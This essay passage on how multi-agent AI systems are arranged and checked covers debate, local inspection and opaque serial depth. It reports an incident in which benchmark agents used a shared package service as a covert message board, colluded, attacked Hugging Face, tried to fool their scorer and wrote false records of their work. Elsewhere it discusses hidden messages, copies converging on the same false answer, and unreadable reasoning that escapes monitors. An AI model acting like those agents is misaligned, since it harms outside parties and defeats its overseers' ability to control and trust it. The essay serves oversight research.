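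Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also weakened when the student's instructions during testing differed from those during training. In one case, a preference for wolves fell from 50% of answers to 13%, close to the 9% before training. However, Tang and colleagues obtained the effect by training all of a very small model, so LoRA is not always necessary.

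The finding bears most directly on distillation. In amplification, teacher and student share a base model, which is the condition most favourable to subliminal learning. If the copies have an unwanted trait, removing every answer that mentions it may not stop the next model from acquiring it. The students in the experiments changed through training, so the results don't show that workers would change merely by reading one another's messages. Language models may still be able to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which would make a permitted channel hard to police.

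### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart built their own network. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and had disabled some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. But the sandboxes all got software packages from one internal service.

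Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Agents that could not solve their task searched for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the shared service, and began using the service as a message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

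The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, produced with a researcher from Redwood Research. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message on July 8. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the attackers gained access to parts of its production systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day.

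The agents divided their work much as a company might. They developed rules for claiming tasks, stopping experiments and vetoing one another's plans, but the rules sometimes broke down. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of those assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest, occasionally under pressure from the agents that had recruited them to do so.

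OpenAI's report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the benchmark, but METR concluded that the agents chiefly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR's reading fits the agents' written reasoning better, since many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Agents were also generally inclined to help their "peers", and joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

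METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so numerous and long that the investigators relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records METR noticed were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says it knows of no important undisclosed removals.

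Most of the agents were copies of one unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and believes they kept the habit when the tool was unavailable. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The copies therefore shared a tendency to look for one another before any of them had sent a message. An agent had set up a separate, less popular board about five hours before the main one.

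This tendency persisted after OpenAI closed a channel. Agents had left each other notes in the shared service since May. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 after finding that agents had compromised it. OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7, and the new board appeared the next day.

### The topology OpenAI designed and the one it had

OpenAI's design had no links between agents, which made it more restrictive than a tree, where siblings share a parent. Yet every agent had a link to the package service, and any agent that could write something there could communicate with any other that could read it. For 1,200 agents, that connects 719,400 pairs. The coordinator and its chains of assignments then added a tree-like structure on top of this network.

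A topology includes every route that information can take, whether or not the designers intended it. A shared file, a store of saved answers or a common set of tools can connect workers that aren't allowed to write to each other. Even a service meant to be read-only can become a channel if one worker's use of it leaves traces that another can see.

The incident does not refute Drexler, because it met most of his conditions for collusion. The agents were similar, dealt with one another repeatedly and could see what others posted, and a cheat that one of them found could help the rest. Only their large number counted against collusion. One agent judged the attack malicious and decided not to join, but the system was not set up so that one refusal would stop the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours and were active during the attack, over 90% took part. The incident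 does show how easily limited communication, one of his conditions for preventing collusion, can fail. OpenAI had limited communication on purpose and believed the limit was working.

OpenAI has since begun adding automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and separate layers of isolation, so that one failure does not open a route. It also reports that agents given the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task. That result comes from OpenAI's own preliminary tests, and a lower rate per agent matters less when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If each of 20,000 agents has an independent one in 10,000 chance of opening a channel, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

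### What removing links leaves in place

In a network, workers can arrange to collude through the messages they are allowed to send. Workers in a chain cannot negotiate, because later workers cannot reply to earlier ones. However, an early worker can leave a suggestion in the notes, and a later copy with the same aims may recognise and follow it. Of the three, a tree guards best against open coordination because a parent can refuse to pass messages between siblings, but this only works if the branches share no files, tools or stored answers.

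Siblings can still coordinate without communicating if the same choice is obvious to all of them. Suppose two helpers try to mislead their parent by giving the same false answer. If there are 1,024 plausible false answers and each helper picks one at random, they match about once in 1,024 attempts. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so they always match. Fixed answer formats, which help with containment, therefore make this kind of coordination easier. Longer answers are only a partial remedy, because copies may not choose at random. The models that Kim, Garg and colleagues compared often chose the same wrong answer without trying to coordinate.

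A parent can make coordination harder by hiding which helpers are checking each other. If the parent also mixes answers containing known mistakes with real ones, a helper that approves everything will soon approve a known mistake. The test works only while helpers cannot tell it from a real check, and it may miss a shared blind spot if the planted mistakes are all of kinds the model notices.

Using a different model for checks addresses the similarity between copies more directly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of the weaker open models. A mixed panel did not always have the most accurate majority, though, because weaker judges make more mistakes. A weaker model may still be a useful checker if it can recognise faults that it could not avoid in its own work. The parts of the tree that need cooperation can then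 keep using copies of one model, while a model with different training and no access to the same shared services does the checking.

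## What an inspector must read in each topology

An inspector with different training may catch errors that the workers share, but it still has to read their work. If it must read everything, checking takes about as long as doing the job, so work is checkable only if the inspector can judge it from small pieces.

### Local checks

A local check covers one worker. The inspector sees the question, the sub-questions the worker asked, the replies and the worker's answer, and decides whether the answer follows. Suppose a worker is asked whether a character in a novel left her family because of money. One helper reports that her husband had debts, another reports that she never knew about them, and the worker answers yes. The inspector can reject that answer without reading the novel.

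In a tree, the inspector checks whether each worker's answer follows from the replies it received. She can assume those replies are true during that check, because each one is checked one level down. At the bottom, she compares the answers with the pages. If those answers are right and every answer above follows from the replies below it, the top answer is right too. A four-level tree in which each worker above the bottom asks ten questions has 1,111 workers, so it needs 1,111 checks, each with at most ten replies to read.

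In a chain, the inspector compares a worker's notes with the notes that worker received and the pages that worker read. This catches false statements but can miss omissions. Suppose the reader of chapter two leaves out an umbrella in the hall. Her notes are accurate, so they pass. The reader of chapter thirty needs to know who owned an umbrella, finds none in the notes, and reports that the answer isn't in the book. Her report follows from the notes she received, so it passes too. To find the mistake, the inspector has to compare the question from chapter thirty with the text of chapter two, but she isn't told which earlier chapter to open. This problem doesn't arise if the notes contain everything later steps need, as in the Towers of Hanoi run.

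In a network, a worker's reply can depend on everything she has read so far and the order in which she read it. Suppose a colleague tells her that the stranger at the door is the husband's brother, then writes again to say that he is a creditor. If she tells her manager that the stranger is the brother, she has reasoned correctly if she has read only the first message, but made a mistake if she has read both. The inspector cannot tell which happened without knowing when she read each message, and ten messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders.

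Strong HCH causes the same difficulty because its workers persist. Ought notes that once workers accept follow-up messages, a workspace no longer has a single question and answer, and suggests recording the workspace as a sequence of observations and actions. An inspector would have to read that sequence up to the reply she is checking.

### Channels among fifty workers

Fifty workers in a chain have 49 channels between them. A tree also has 49, because every worker except the one at the top has exactly one parent. If every worker can write to every other, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 channels, 25 times as many.

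| | Chain | Tree | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, 50 workers | 49 | 49 | 1,225 |
| Channels, 100 workers | 99 | 99 | 4,950 |
| What a local check covers | Notes received, new material, notes passed on | Question, replies, answer | Everything the worker has read, in order |
| What it can miss | Omissions that matter later | A poor choice of sub-questions | Errors in the senders' own histories |

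If each channel carries 200 words, the inspector must read 9,800 words in the chain or the tree and 245,000 in the network. A shared message board needs only 50 links, one for each worker, but every worker can read everything on it. A low channel count helps an inspector only if each channel leads to few readers. The count also has to include channels that nobody planned, such as the package service in the July 2026 incident.

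### Following one disputed path

Even in a tree, checking every worker takes a lot of work. Christiano's ten-level example would need 1.1 billion local checks. Debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, *AI safety via debate*, 2018) avoids most of them because the judge follows only the disputed path, as in the hidden-image game.

To dispute the top answer, a debater names one reply she considers wrong, then one wrong reply beneath that, and so on to the bottom. In the ten-level tree, this path passes through ten workers. Adding another level multiplies the number of workers by ten but adds only one step to the path, so the amount to inspect grows with the tree's depth, not its size.

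For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are actually 82,025. The debater says 43,390 are in the lower half of the range and 38,636 in the upper half. The judge confirms that the two figures add up to the total. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the honest debater picks the upper one. After twenty halvings, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

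The debaters can inspect a chain in the same way if its notes are complete. For the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, each debater states where the disks were halfway through. The dispute moves to the first half if they disagree and to the second half if they agree. Twenty rounds are enough to isolate one move.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem that a debate of manageable length can decide, the judge needs to consult the transcript only a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the question's length therefore adds only a fixed number of consultations.

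All this depends on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe debate as a process in which two debaters understand the full tree and a human verifies one path down it. If the debaters don't understand the full tree, they may follow the wrong path.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this happened when people debated physics questions. The team had already fixed several simpler problems. For example, a dishonest debater could make only true claims that were misleading together, so the team added a question to each round about which answer those claims better supported, a local check that the debaters can dispute. But they found no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can say which step is at fault.

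Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, she could factor the number. She can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about her proof that the quick test works.

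Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking her proof. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom of the tree to favour the honest side.

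Random checks help only if false conclusions require many false steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A hundred random checks will find the error about 10% of the time. If a false conclusion required at least 50 wrong steps, the same checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be rightly confident from long experience but unable to write out an argument that a layperson can check. They thought amplification might face the same limit, since its trees can also contain sub-questions that the model cannot answer reliably.

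One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is for one debater to write out every step of the argument and the other to stop at a step she claims is wrong. The human judges only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument. But a million-step argument requires a million written steps, so the debaters lose the saving in work that a tree was supposed to provide.

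### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep the tree topology. One model, the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a sub-claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that sub-claim further. At the bottom of the tree, human judgment replaces the estimates.

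Suppose the prover makes ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and challenges its estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the flaw, and the prover gains on average only if it has information that the estimator missed.

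For an honest prover to win, we must assume that it can answer every sub-question in its own argument and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, ρ is 10. If it rests on the majority of a large set of studies, two-thirds of which support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

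The estimator's protection against a dishonest prover does not require stability. The method cannot distinguish a correct but delicate argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This prevents some false conclusions from winning, but it also excludes the delicate honest arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano. The bound on the estimator's work also limits how widely each claim can branch, because it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

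### Reasoning between readable outputs

Local checks and debates cover only what workers write down, but a worker may also reason without writing anything. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much unwritten reasoning a model's design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest series of calculations a model can make without passing through a readable output. The paper counts simple operations that must happen one after another, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten steps.

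In a Transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a written token. However long the model reasons in text, the serial steps it can take without writing a token are therefore limited to those in a single pass. The calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more exactly which outputs count as readable. The model must first have learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. Developers must not add symbols with no human meaning, or train the model to use words as a code for its internal states. For a standard Transformer with L layers, d numbers in each internal state and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

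L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, states of 16,384 numbers and a text of 1,048,576 tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100.

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure. If current trends continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year, but a design change could increase it much faster. If the model with a depth of 9,300 fed its final state back into its first layer 1,000 times instead of writing tokens, its depth would be 9.3 million.

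The measure shows how much unreadable reasoning is possible, not how clear the written reasoning is. Under this measure, text that becomes garbled during training still counts as readable. A low depth also doesn't guarantee that monitoring works. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist said the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think greater depth may have contributed.

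### When workers exchange internal states

Text messages between workers don't add to opaque depth, because an inspector can read each one. If workers send their internal states instead, one worker's unreadable reasoning continues in the next, and the depth depends on the topology. The table assumes 50 workers with a depth of 9,300 each, and one pass through the model per message. The tree has a manager, seven middle managers and 42 helpers, and workers in the network exchange 20 rounds of messages.

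| Topology | Passes on the longest path | Depth with text | Depth with internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 50 | 9,300 | 465,000 |
| Tree | 5 | 9,300 | 46,500 |
| Network | 20 | 9,300 | 186,000 |

In all three topologies, the intermediate questions and replies are lists of numbers, so an inspector can read only the original question and the final answer. She can no longer check each intermediate step on its own. The tree has the shortest unreadable path because a question passes down through three levels and the answer returns through two. The chain has the longest, and the network's path grows with every round.

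Developers may still want such messages because they can carry far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a state of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 262,144 bits. That is about 10,000 times the 26-bit input that Christiano felt fairly safe about, so using these messages also threatens the safety that comes from keeping inputs small.

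Sharing internal states doesn't always add depth. In Hogwild! Inference, the shared cache lets a higher layer use what a lower layer computed for another line of reasoning, but information still returns to the first layer only as text. This no longer holds if layers at different depths share one cache.

Depth alone also understates the effect of many workers sharing internal states. If a model already reasons for a long time without text, connecting 50 copies through their internal states may hardly lengthen the longest path, but it joins 50 unreadable computations into one. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the total computation in any group of models connected without readable text.

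Translating the states into words might not restore the readable points. If a model learns to encode states as text so accurately that another model can reconstruct them, the words may become an arbitrary code. Inspectors might instead use tools that interpret the states directly. Google DeepMind researchers report that they can often understand the hidden states of DiffusionGemma, a model that uses them alongside text. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such tools can fully replace readable reasoning and expect them to work less well on larger models.

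### Turning the tree into data

A computation can fail even when its messages are readable and every step passes its local check. Ought's "reflect" command addresses such cases by turning the tree into data. The worker who gives the command can pass helpers a pointer to this data, and they can then examine how the computation reached its answer. Meta-execution, by contrast, plans each step in advance.

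The data could also include the workspaces above the worker who gives the command. If she doesn't know which unit of measurement her parent needs, she can have helpers look it up there instead of asking a follow-up question. This keeps the pattern of one question and one answer, but it weakens other protections. Her helpers can read the original question, and if the data covers other branches, a corrupted worker's text can reach people who had no link to that worker.

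The difficulty of the inspection depends on the question. An inspector can count the workers who relied on a certain assumption by having each helper examine one workspace and pass up a yes or no. Checking whether any two workers used the same word in different senses may require helpers to compare workspaces in pairs. The tree of 1,111 workers has 616,605 pairs, and a failure may involve three or more workers.

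Ought calls the underlying difficulty a bootstrapping issue. A group that could reason well about large computations could find out why its divided reasoning fails and correct the failures. But the inspectors also work in small pieces, so the group may need to be good at reflection before it can use reflection to improve. Inspecting the inspectors' tree in the same way produces another tree with the same difficulty.
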